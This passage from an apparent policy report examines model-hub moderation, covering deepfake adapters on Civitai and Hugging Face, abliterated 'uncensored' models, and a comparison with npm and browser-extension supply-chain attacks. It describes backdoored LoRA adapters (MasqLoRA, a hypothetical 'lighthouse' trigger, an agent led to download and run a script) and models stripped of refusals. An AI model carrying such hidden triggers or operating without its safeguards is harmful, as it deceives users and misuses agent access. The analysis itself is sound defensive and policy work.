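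Anyone can report a repository through a menu on its page. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that the report opens a public discussion, where the uploader can reply and other users can add what they know. This procedure works poorly for a woman who finds an adapter for making fake nude pictures of her, because her report could draw more attention to the file. In a letter of July 30, 2026, US senator Margaret Hassan (2026) asked the company to describe how people in this position can notify it.

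After reviewing a report, staff can lower a repository's ranking, tag it "Not for All Audiences" or ask the uploader to change it, according to the clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority*. They can also disable access or close the account. An uploader who disagrees can complain by email or go to an out-of-court dispute body.

Gorwa and Veale found that hubs generally avoid removing a model that has any beneficial use, and prefer to make it harder to find or use, for example by requiring visitors to log in or accept a license. These measures probably deter some casual users, but anyone who gets past them can run the file without further restriction. Hubs don't verify the contact details that people give, so Gorwa and Veale suggest that such measures may be little more than "friction theatre".

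Hugging Face has also removed models that many people would consider legitimate. In 2023 it took down a model that apparently let users make China's leader, Xi Jinping, sing. Staff cited the license of the underlying software, which prohibited political activities. The company later said the rights holder had requested the removal, and Gorwa and Veale could not tell whether officials were involved. GitHub had apparently refused to remove similar voice models worldwide when Chinese authorities asked in 2021. A hub that enforces every license its uploaders choose may remove political satire.

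### The dispute over abliterated models

In July 2026, more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face were tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), a report for the news site Transformer. The lower count by 10a Labs ended in March and left out compressed copies.

In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 that had "abliterated for offensive cyber" in its name. Audnai, the account that had published it, was still offering another abliterated version in November. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it, and Audnai claimed that it refused only 7.5 percent of harmful requests. A third version, from the account dealignai, was also still available. Its makers described it as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and said that in tests it had produced working ransomware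 and programs that record keystrokes.

Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed only one of them. The policy's wording could explain why it treated Audnai's two versions differently, because a model that answers any question isn't necessarily "designed" to break into computers. But it can't explain why dealignai's model stayed up, since its makers advertised it for attacks. If Audnai's two versions had similar weights, the same ability was still available under another name after the takedown.

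Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, a free tool for removing refusals, argues that removing them simply "turns a model into an answering machine" and doesn't show that anyone will misuse it. People who want such a model can also make one themselves, so a takedown won't stop a determined criminal. Security researchers have legitimate reasons to study attacks. GitHub allows tools that both attackers and defenders can use because it considers publishing them a net benefit to the security community.

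Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but sees a big difference between that and offering the finished models to everyone. The underlying models are also becoming more capable. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 had written working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts. That figure is not a success rate against current browsers, since known flaws mainly endanger people who haven't updated theirs. In a separate set of tests, GLM-5.3 with its safety restrictions removed complied with every harmful request. Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research with colleagues helped make abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker of feeling "a bit torn".

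The argument that people can make their own is strongest for small models, which a hobbyist can alter on a home computer. It is probably weaker for very large ones, because running a compressed, ready-made copy takes less equipment than altering the full model. Hugging Face could at least apply its existing rule consistently and remove every model that its maker advertises for use in attacks. General versions would remain available, so legitimate users would lose little, but the public wouldn't be much safer.

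### Adapters of real people on Civitai

Most adapters on Civitai are for image generation, so visitors can judge a model by the large sample images on its page. Users can also rate the model, comment on it and share pictures they have made with it. Many pages list "trigger words", which a user types to call up the adapter's character or style. The uploader announces these words for people to use, so they are unrelated to backdoors.

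Many of the characters are real people. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, examined models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". They found that these models were almost all for making realistic pictures of identifiable people:

| Models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, to December 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Models | 34,439 |
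| LoRA adapters among them | 27,549 (80%) |
| Downloads since November 2022 | 14,908,183 |
| Accounts that had uploaded at least one | 2,804 |
| Uploads by the most active account | 975 |
| New models in December 2024 | Almost 2,400 |

The tag also covered models of people who were not celebrities, including one person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Some uploaders said they had trained their models on only 20 photographs, and according to one tutorial, an adapter could be finished in 15 minutes on a consumer graphics card.

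Hawkins and colleagues also labeled 15,349 of the more heavily used models from the Stable Diffusion and Flux image-generation families. They identified 2,081 that imitated real people, 1,884 on Civitai and 197 on Hugging Face. Judging by the names, 96 percent of these depicted women. For ethical reasons the researchers generated no images, so they had to infer each model's purpose from its name and description, as most moderators do.

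At the time, Civitai prohibited "portraying people in any mature or suggestive context", but the rule covered only images on the site, not what a model could produce elsewhere. An uploader could therefore publish an adapter for making sexual pictures of an actress as long as the sample images showed her fully dressed. Hawkins and colleagues call this a loophole. Of the "Celebrity" models, 14.5 percent were tagged "sexy" but only 0.2 percent were tagged "nude". The researchers suspect that some uploaders avoided the word "nude" to stay within the rules, though others may have had no interest in nudity.

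Civitai seems to have enforced its rule about children better. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed for realistic pictures of minors, and the company reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimized for child sexual abuse material. But the researchers could find only models whose name or description revealed their purpose. Gorwa and Veale point out a similar weakness in Civitai's manual checks, which in 2023 seemed to apply only to models the uploader had marked as representing a real person or a minor.

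Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hubs could ban the most active uploaders, and their figures support this. Half of the 2,804 accounts uploaded one "Celebrity" model each, so the other half supplied about 96 percent of the total. A ban would have worked only until those people opened new accounts, but they would have lost their followers and ratings.

### The 2025 ban and the move to Hugging Face

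In 2025 Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from the companies that process its customers' card payments. Gorwa and Veale had suggested in 2023 that outsiders might influence an uncooperative hub through its income. The figures from Hawkins and colleagues describe the site before the ban, so they don't show how well Civitai has enforced it.

404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that by July 2025, users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. That is about one for every seven "Celebrity" models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai, so the ban probably reduced the number that people could easily find, unless most of the others reappeared elsewhere. The models had moved to a hub with stricter written rules, because Hugging Face already prohibited publishing content without the consent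 of the people it represents. But they were still online more than a week after the 404 Media report, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described more than a dozen LoRA adapters from a single user for making fake nude pictures of political figures and commentators, including sitting members of Congress and a top US judge. The file names showed that they were meant for BigLust, a model that people use mainly to generate pornography. Hugging Face had removed some or all of the content of most accounts that Transformer had reported in 2025, but those accounts still seemed to exist and many similar tools remained. The company appears to remove content that journalists report but leave up much of the rest.

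The law did not clearly require it to do more. Sharing such pictures without consent was illegal in the United States and the United Kingdom, but neither country had an explicit ban in force on distributing the tools. The UK had passed one that had not yet taken effect.

Hugging Face has more control over Spaces, the applications that users host on its site, because it can see what people ask for and could filter the results. The European watchdog AI Forensics tested the nine most widely used image-editing Spaces, and seven of them undressed a woman in response to a plain request. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) adds that only 3 percent of the Spaces the group audited had any moderation. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reports that 73 percent of the requests it monitored were sexual. Of those, 83 percent sought to undress or otherwise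 sexualize a person. By the group's count, 95 percent targeted women and 6.7 percent targeted a minor. These figures describe the Spaces it monitored, not Hugging Face's users in general.

France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission and two French authorities, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026). Hugging Face had not changed its written rules by late October. The rules already prohibited this material, so the company's problem was enforcing them.

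### What sample images leave out

It is easier to check whether an image adapter works as advertised than whether a text adapter does. If an adapter is advertised as producing watercolor landscapes, a visitor can look at ten samples and see whether it does. A few sample answers from a medical adapter are much less informative, because a reader needs medical knowledge to judge them and, even if they are correct, the next answer may be wrong.

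A hidden effect in an image adapter can be as hard to find as one in a text adapter. *When LoRA Betrays* (2026) describes an attack called MasqLoRA, which hides a backdoor in an ordinary-looking image adapter. The attacker trains the adapter on a few examples, each pairing a trigger word with a target image. The paper reports that the attack worked 99.8 percent of the time and that, without the trigger, the model's output was indistinguishable from a clean model's.

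An uploader could therefore fill a backdoored watercolor adapter's page with genuine watercolor samples by leaving the trigger out of the prompts. Pictures that other users share are better evidence because the uploader didn't choose them, and an unexpected picture is easier to recognize than a slightly biased answer. But users' pictures won't reveal a trigger that only the attacker knows.

### An open purpose and a concealed one

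Moderators would have very different evidence about one of the adapters that Transformer found and the cooking adapter with the "lighthouse" trigger:

| | Adapter for fake nudes of a politician | Cooking adapter with a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Name and description | Reveal the purpose | Accurately promise better cooking advice |
| Ordinary use | Produces the harmful pictures | Produces good advice |
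| Likely complaints | From the politician or journalists | None, because users don't recognize the fault |
| Result under the rules | Removal, if staff act on the evidence | Stays online |

The content rules clearly cover the politician's case. A moderator can identify the violation from the file name without running the model, and a program could find similar files by searching for "BigLust". Gorwa and Veale recommend such keyword searches, along with staff who look for problematic models instead of waiting for reports.

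The cooking adapter probably breaks the rules as well. Hugging Face's 2023 list prohibited "intentionally deceptive" content, which would include a hidden paid recommendation for cinnamon. But nothing on the page would lead a moderator to suspect it, and keyword searches would find only recipes. The rules become useful if someone else discovers the trigger. Gorwa and Veale propose standard "evidence packs" to show what information a complaint about a model should include. For the cooking adapter, a pack could contain the adapter's hash, the base model's name, and answers to the same question with and without the word "lighthouse". A moderator could repeat the comparison in a few minutes.

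Some uploaders hide an adapter's purpose from moderators but not from its users. They could rename the politician's adapter "portrait-v3", post harmless samples and explain its real use in a private chat group. Gorwa and Veale cite a 404 Media investigation that found Civitai users hiding their intentions with coded training methods. Stricter rules about names and descriptions encourage this kind of hiding. A moderator who ran "portrait-v3" would still have a good chance of exposing it, because it would keep drawing the same woman. The cooking adapter would be harder to expose this way, because it would produce only recipes until someone typed the trigger.

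### Copies and derivatives after a takedown

Removing a repository stops new downloads from that page but doesn't delete the copies on users' computers. Before Civitai's ban, the average "Celebrity" model had about 430 downloads. Some users prepare for takedowns. When Civitai tightened its rules in 2023, one user described spending an hour downloading every celebrity model they had liked. In 2024 the company began advertising a storage feature called Vault, promising that "even if your favorite resource is deleted from Civitai you retain access".

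After something is taken down, other people republish their copies. In 2019 the creator of DeepNude, a program that turned photographs of women into fake nudes, withdrew it after a public outcry. GitHub removed copies that others had posted, but Gorwa and Veale still found several there in late 2023. GitHub's rules now prohibit projects designed to make sexual images of people without their consent, but as on Hugging Face, somebody still has to find each new copy. When judging a project, GitHub's staff consider how it is configured and marketed.

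Blocking a removed adapter's hash stops only exact copies. The hub could find some merged versions through its model family tree or by subtracting the base model's weights from the merged model's. The difference is harder to interpret if the uploader has added other adapters or trained the model further.

The hub also can't control pictures that people have already made. In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) argues that takedown laws can't reach harm people produce with tools on their own computers, because these laws apply only after a picture exists. More than a month after authorities seized one major deepfake site, Shultz could still find 47 records from it through Google.

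Takedowns still make an adapter harder to get for people who haven't found it yet. Someone with 20 photographs and a suitable graphics card can train a replacement, but many people who would download an adapter won't train one. The re-uploads on Hugging Face were also harder to browse than the originals on Civitai, because Hugging Face's pages don't center on a gallery of sample pictures.

People who have a copy of a removed adapter also need to know why the hub removed it, especially if the reason was a concealed backdoor. Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan but left its page and the discussion online, whereas it deleted the pages of the Xi Jinping models. If the hub removed the cooking adapter but kept a page with the file's hash and a description of the trigger, users could identify their copies and stop using them.

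## How package registries and browser-extension stores compare

Package registries and browser-extension stores have dealt with harmful uploads, and with copies that survive a takedown, for much longer than model hubs have. Programmers download packages, which are ready-made pieces of code, from registries such as npm, the main one for JavaScript. Extensions are small programs that people add to their web browsers, usually from stores run by Google, Microsoft and other browser makers. Attackers have used both packages and extensions to reach millions of computers.

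This history is the basis of an argument from analogy about adapters:

1. On package registries and extension stores, almost anyone can upload, users rely on reputation, and strangers reuse one another's work.
2. These conditions led to repeated attacks.
3. Adapter hubs have the same conditions.
4. Adapter hubs should therefore expect repeated attacks.

The conclusion already holds for malicious code, as the counterfeit Qwen2 models and the Malspark scan showed. It is less certain for backdoors in an adapter's weights.

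### Attacks on packages

In 2018 event-stream, a package for handling streams of data, averaged about two million downloads a week, according to Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues in *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident*. CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability* describes how a newcomer called right9ctrl made useful contributions, won the original developer's trust and became the package's owner. In September, right9ctrl released a version of event-stream that depended on a second package, flatmap-stream. The flatmap-stream files on GitHub looked harmless, but the copy on npm contained hidden code.

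The hidden code in the event-stream attack stole account details only when it ran as part of Copay, a Bitcoin wallet, so Copay worked like the trigger of a backdoor. Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018) reports 8 million downloads over the two and a half months before a user noticed the strange dependency and reported it.

The attack on xz, a compression tool that many versions of Linux include, took longer to prepare. Someone using the name Jia Tan worked on the project for several years and became a maintainer, according to CNCF's *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz*. Two releases in early 2024 contained a backdoor that let the attacker run commands through SSH, the standard program for logging in to a remote computer. Larhzu, the project's founder, confirmed that Jia Tan had created and signed both releases.

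The xz backdoor ran only commands signed with the attacker's secret key, so nobody could have triggered it by guessing. Goldwasser and colleagues described a similar signature-based backdoor for classifiers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the xz backdoor in March 2024 while investigating why logins had become about half a second slower. According to TechRepublic's *XZ Utils Supply Chain Attack*, it would have reached Linux systems worldwide only a few days later.

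Shai-Hulud, a worm that appeared on npm in September 2025, spread quickly. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for passwords and access keys, published them on GitHub and infected the developer's other packages. Krebs on Security (2025) reported at least 187 infected packages on September 16, including some from the security company CrowdStrike. A week later, *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reported more than 500.

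The 2026 attack most relevant to adapters began on May 10, when someone proposed a change to TanStack, a popular set of tools for building websites. TanStack's automated build system ran the attacker's code while checking the proposal. That code altered stored files that the system also used for official releases. The next day a TanStack developer approved an unrelated change, and the release process used the altered files. Unit 42 reported that 84 malicious versions of 42 packages appeared within six minutes. One of these packages had 12.7 million downloads a week.

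Outsiders noticed the TanStack attack within about 20 minutes. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) adds that the attack could have lasted much longer if the malware hadn't accidentally broken the project's tests. By the end of the day, the worm had spread to 169 npm packages, including the AI company Mistral's official JavaScript software.

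An even larger outbreak, ChainDrop, started on August 4. CPO Magazine's *Self-Propagating Malware ChainDrop Hits Over 400 NPM Packages* reports that Microsoft counted more than 400 infected packages and the security company Aikido counted at least 868. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that people normally install these packages over two billion times a month. That figure measures how widely the packages are used, not how many computers the worm infected.

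### Attacks on browser extensions

An extension can change owners without its users knowing. The Great Suspender, which saved memory by pausing unused browser tabs, had about two million users when its developer sold it to an unnamed buyer in 2020. A later version could run code from a remote server, a change that didn't appear in the public source code. Google removed the extension from its store in February 2021 and disabled it in users' browsers.

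Attackers still buy browser extensions to distribute malware. *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads* (Zanki, August 2026) describes one such campaign. TechSpot's *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users* (2026) reports that it reached 80,000 users, and Whale Alert's *Malicious Chrome and Edge extensions targeted crypto wallets and crypto platform logins* (2026) reports that the attackers had bought some of the extensions from their original developers.

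The data-security company Cyberhaven lost control of its extension in December 2024 without selling it. An employee followed a link in an email that seemed to come from Google's store and gave an attacker's application permission to publish updates. On December 25, the attacker released a malicious version of the extension, which had about 400,000 users. Cyberhaven's staff discovered it late that day and withdrew it within an hour.

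Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users* describes five extensions from the ShadyPanda group that worked as advertised for years, until an update in mid-2024 made them download new code every hour. One of them, Clean Master, had more than 200,000 installs and had earned "Featured" and "Verified" labels, according to Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda’s Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025). Information Age quotes Tuval Admoni of the security company Koi, who described the method as "build trust, accumulate users, then weaponise via a single update".

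### How close the likeness is

Adapter hubs most resemble package registries and extension stores in letting anyone upload, and they are if anything more open. Google reviews extensions before it publishes them, and npm now scans each new package version before anyone can install it. Hugging Face also scans files, but visitors can download them while the scan is still running.

Reputation also works in much the same way on model hubs. Attackers can buy it, as they did with fake GitHub stars, or earn it, as right9ctrl, Jia Tan and ShadyPanda did. Someone could publish a good adapter, wait for downloads and then replace the weights, and the repository would keep its likes. The Mir2k account did something similar when it replaced its harmless chat templates a few days after uploading its models.

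Adapters resemble packages less closely in how strangers reuse them. Most people who ran event-stream hadn't chosen it but had installed another program that depended on it, directly or through other packages. An adapter needs a base model, but hardly anything depends on the adapter unless someone merges it into another model and publishes the result. A typical adapter also has far fewer users than event-stream, so an attacker would need many adapters to reach as many people.

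Attackers also gain less from an adapter's weights than from a malicious package or extension, because weights can't steal passwords or spread to other computers by themselves. The analogy therefore gives good reason to expect attackers to abuse trust on adapter hubs, but less reason to expect them to do it through the weights.

The xz case, however, shows that someone was willing to spend years on a backdoor that nobody else could use, so the difficulty of making a well-hidden backdoor does not rule one out. But success would have given that attacker access to computers around the world. Few adapters would give an attacker comparable access, although a backdoor in a widely used merged model might be worth more effort.

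### Which defenses carry over

Software defenses that protect accounts and files mostly work for adapters too, but those that require someone to understand the contents mostly don't.

| Defense | Use for packages and extensions | Use for an adapter's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Source review | Reveals what the code does | None; nobody can read a trigger in the weights |
| Comparison of versions | Reveals added code | Reveals that weights changed, but not the effect |
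| Reproducible builds | Reveal tampering between source and release | Little at present |
| Lockfiles | Keep the tested version | The same |
| Signed provenance | Identifies the build system | Could identify the training system |
| Publisher authentication | Makes accounts harder to steal | The same |
| Store review | Stops some bad uploads | Depends on tests of behavior |
| Permissions | Limit an extension's access | None for answers; an agent's tools can have limits |
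| Sandboxing | Contains harmful code | Contains actions, but not text |
| Remote removal | Can disable installed extensions | None for files on users' computers |

#### Source review and comparison of versions

Reviewers can read a package's code line by line, and for a new version they need to read only the lines that changed. They can sometimes spot a malicious version at a glance. In June 2026 an attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to publish malicious versions of at least 32 packages. According to Unit 42, one package's main file grew from about 200 kilobytes to 4.29 megabytes, a reliable sign of tampering.

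Someone can also compare two versions of an adapter by subtracting one weight update from the other:

D = s₂B₂A₂ − s₁B₁A₁

The result D shows exactly how much each weight changed, and it has a rank of at most 16 if both versions have rank 8. But retraining the cooking adapter on the same recipes with different random starting values would change nearly every number in the file, and so would training it on recipes plus the "lighthouse" examples. The file size would be the same in both cases. A reviewer would see millions of small changes either way and couldn't tell which came from the backdoor.

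Comparing versions still has some use. If a publisher describes an update as a spelling correction to the model card but the weight file's hash also changes, users have good reason to ask why. They can also give both versions the same thousand questions and read the answers that differ. This would reveal a general change in behavior, though probably not a backdoor.

Attackers can also make code hard to read. The code in flatmap-stream was scrambled, and part of the xz backdoor was disguised as test data. But scrambled code in a package is a warning sign, because most honest programmers have no reason to include it. Unreadable weights in an adapter are not a warning sign, because a harmless adapter's weights are just as unreadable.

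#### Reproducible builds and training data

In a reproducible build, anyone who starts from the same source code gets an identical finished file. A mismatch shows that something was added between the source and the release. This check would have helped against ChainDrop, because Microsoft found that many of the malicious versions had no matching change in the source. It should also have exposed the TanStack packages, since a rebuild on a clean computer would not have included the altered files.

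Training an adapter twice usually doesn't give identical weights. A bigger difficulty is that many uploaders don't publish their training data, which is the closest thing an adapter has to source code.

When the training data is available, a person may be able to read it. Lelle's fully effective backdoor needed 25 poisoned examples among 546 ordinary ones. At 30 seconds each, someone could read all 571 in less than five hours, and would have a fair chance of noticing that 25 began with the same reference to an internet standard. Planted cooking posts about lighthouses might look more natural. After reading the examples, the reviewer could train a new adapter on them instead of using the stranger's weights, much as a cautious programmer builds a program from source instead of downloading the finished file.

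#### Lockfiles and waiting periods

A lockfile records the exact version and hash of every package a project uses. JFrog's *npm v12's Biggest Security Change* describes an attack on Mastra, a set of programming tools. The attacker made Mastra's packages depend on version 1.11.21 of another package or any compatible newer version, then published a malicious version 1.11.22 the next day. New installations fetched it automatically. A project whose lockfile specified 1.11.21 would have kept the harmless version.

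Pinning an adapter and its base model to exact revisions gives the same protection as a lockfile. In both cases the user has to choose a good version first, because pinning will also preserve a bad one.

Programmers can also wait before installing a new release. GitHub says its automatic update tool now waits three days before proposing ordinary updates. The delay would have protected its users from the TanStack attack, which outsiders noticed within minutes, but not from the event-stream attack, which went unnoticed for more than two months. A waiting period helps only if someone else examines the release in the meantime and can recognize the problem, which is unlikely for an adapter that misbehaves only on a rare trigger.

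#### Publisher authentication and provenance

GitHub, which runs npm, has made accounts harder to misuse. If someone changes the email address of an important npm account or uses a recovery code, the account can't publish for 72 hours, which gives the real owner time to respond to a theft. Package owners can also choose "staged publishing", in which a new version stays unavailable until a person approves it with a second form of identification. Staged publishing would probably have stopped TanStack's build system from releasing the malicious versions by itself.

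Model hubs could copy both measures without knowing anything about weights, but neither would stop an owner who intends harm. Right9ctrl, Jia Tan and the buyer of The Great Suspender all had legitimate access to their projects.

Signed provenance, which records the system and source used to build a package, has similar limits. TanStack's malicious packages had valid provenance at one of the highest levels in use because TanStack's own system had built them. Unit 42 calls verifying provenance "necessary but no longer sufficient". The Red Hat packages also had valid provenance, and *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, September 2026) reports the same of a package in that campaign. An adapter's provenance could likewise be accurate even if someone had poisoned its training data.

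#### Review before publication

Since July 2026, npm has scanned new versions before making them available. The scan usually takes about five minutes, after which npm publishes the version, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer. Hugging Face could do the same with its existing scanners, so that nobody could download a file before its scan had finished. The delay would be useful for an adapter's weights only if the hub also ran a backdoor detector.

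The security company Socket has adapted a package scanner for model hubs. In *Announcing Experimental Malware Scanning for the Hugging Face Ecosystem*, Jiang (2025) promises that the tool will protect against malware and "backdoors". The listed detections cover imitated names, compromised dependencies, leaked passwords and code that runs when someone loads or uses a model, but none involves prompting an adapted model.

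Another npm rule might work better for model hubs. Some legitimate packages contain security tools that look like malware. According to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), their publishers must now declare this content, include a file explaining its legitimate use, and keep the declaration in later versions. A hub could require the same of abliterated models. Moderators would then have a consistent statement to judge, though it would still be the uploader's own claim.

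#### Permissions, sandboxes and agents

A browser extension lists the permissions it requires, such as access to the user's browsing history or to particular websites, and the browser enforces that list. If an update requires much broader access, Chrome disables the extension until the user agrees. Permissions stop a simple calculator extension from reading someone's email, but an extension that legitimately needs to read web pages can still misuse that access later.

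An adapter's settings file lists its target matrices, and the loading program changes only those. This list looks similar to a browser extension's list of permissions, but a matrix doesn't correspond to a subject. So the uploader can't declare "cooking questions only" in a form that the program could enforce, and the user can't forbid the adapter to recommend products.

In an ordinary chat program, a bad adapter can produce only text, which does harm only if a person believes it or acts on it. That harm can be serious if the text gives a wrong dose of medicine or contains flawed code. In an agent, a program that lets a model use tools, the model can act without waiting for a person. In the TrojanPlugin experiments, an adapter made a model download and run a script.

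Sandboxing, which restricts a program's access to the rest of the computer, works well here. An operator can keep the agent away from private files, limit its internet connections and require a person's approval for purchases. These limits work whatever the adapter's weights contain. But they are set for the agent rather than for each adapter, so an operator who replaces a cooking adapter with a stranger's programming adapter gives the new one the same access unless they change the settings. A sandbox also doesn't prevent slanted answers, because the model is supposed to give answers.

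One advantage of adapters over extensions is that the weights in a pinned safetensors file stay the same, whereas ShadyPanda's extensions could download new code every hour. A backdoor might activate when a certain date appears in the prompt, but the attacker can't give it new instructions by changing a file on a server, unless the model has tools that can fetch them.

#### Remote removal

Google could disable The Great Suspender in users' browsers because Chrome checks installed extensions against the store. Package registries have less control. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* explains that the company removed flatmap-stream and the affected version of event-stream from the registry, but this didn't delete copies already installed. Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack* reports that researchers still found the xz backdoor in a dozen Debian container images on Docker Hub in August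 2025, more than a year after its discovery.

Model hubs are in the same position as npm. Programs such as Ollama could go further by checking each adapter's hash against a public list of harmful files before loading the adapter. This would protect people who never read security news, but only if their copy exactly matched a listed file.

### The objection that registries miss hidden code too

A defender of adapter hubs could say this comparison holds them to an unfair standard. Package registries don't reliably catch hidden code either, and programmers use them every day.

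Package registries and browser-extension stores have both let harmful software through. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes a campaign that had been placing malicious packages on npm since August 2023. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September 2026 npm's new scan missed four releases containing the same worm that had infected hundreds of packages in May, although the worm's hash had been public for months. In October 2026, Tom's Guide's *Over 300 Chrome extensions found hijacking searches of 13.4 million users* reported on 319 malicious extensions. *Experts get Google, Microsoft to pull trusted ModHeader* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the two companies withdrew ModHeader, a trusted extension with 1.6 million installs, in July after researchers found that it could collect users' data.

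Registries remain usable partly because people eventually find the attacks that scanners miss:

| Attack | Time before discovery | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| event-stream | Two and a half months | A user noticed a strange dependency |
| xz | About five weeks | Logins became slower |
| TanStack | About 20 minutes | Outsiders examined the new releases |
| ShadyPanda's five extensions | More than a year after the harmful update | Researchers examined the extensions |

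In all four cases, people could then read the code and confirm what it did. A backdoored adapter gives them much less evidence. It runs at the same speed as a clean adapter of the same size, adds no dependency and opens no internet connection of its own. Anyone who suspects a backdoor still has to find the trigger.

The time before discovery matters because undiscovered attacks accumulate. If attackers publish λ harmful files a year and each remains undiscovered for an average of T years, the number in circulation eventually settles at about

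λ × T

Suppose attackers published 50 backdoored files a year, an invented figure. If people discovered each one after two and a half months, about 10 would be in circulation at any time, compared with about 500 if discovery took ten years. A hub could therefore have fewer attacks than npm but more undiscovered ones.

A malicious package can empty a cryptocurrency wallet within minutes, while a backdoored adapter in a chat program might only make an unwanted recommendation. People can reasonably accept more uncertainty when they have less to lose, so they don't need proof that an adapter has no trigger before using it for casual writing. But in an agent with access to money, private files or publishing keys, a backdoored adapter could do much of the damage that a malicious package does, and people would probably take longer to find it.
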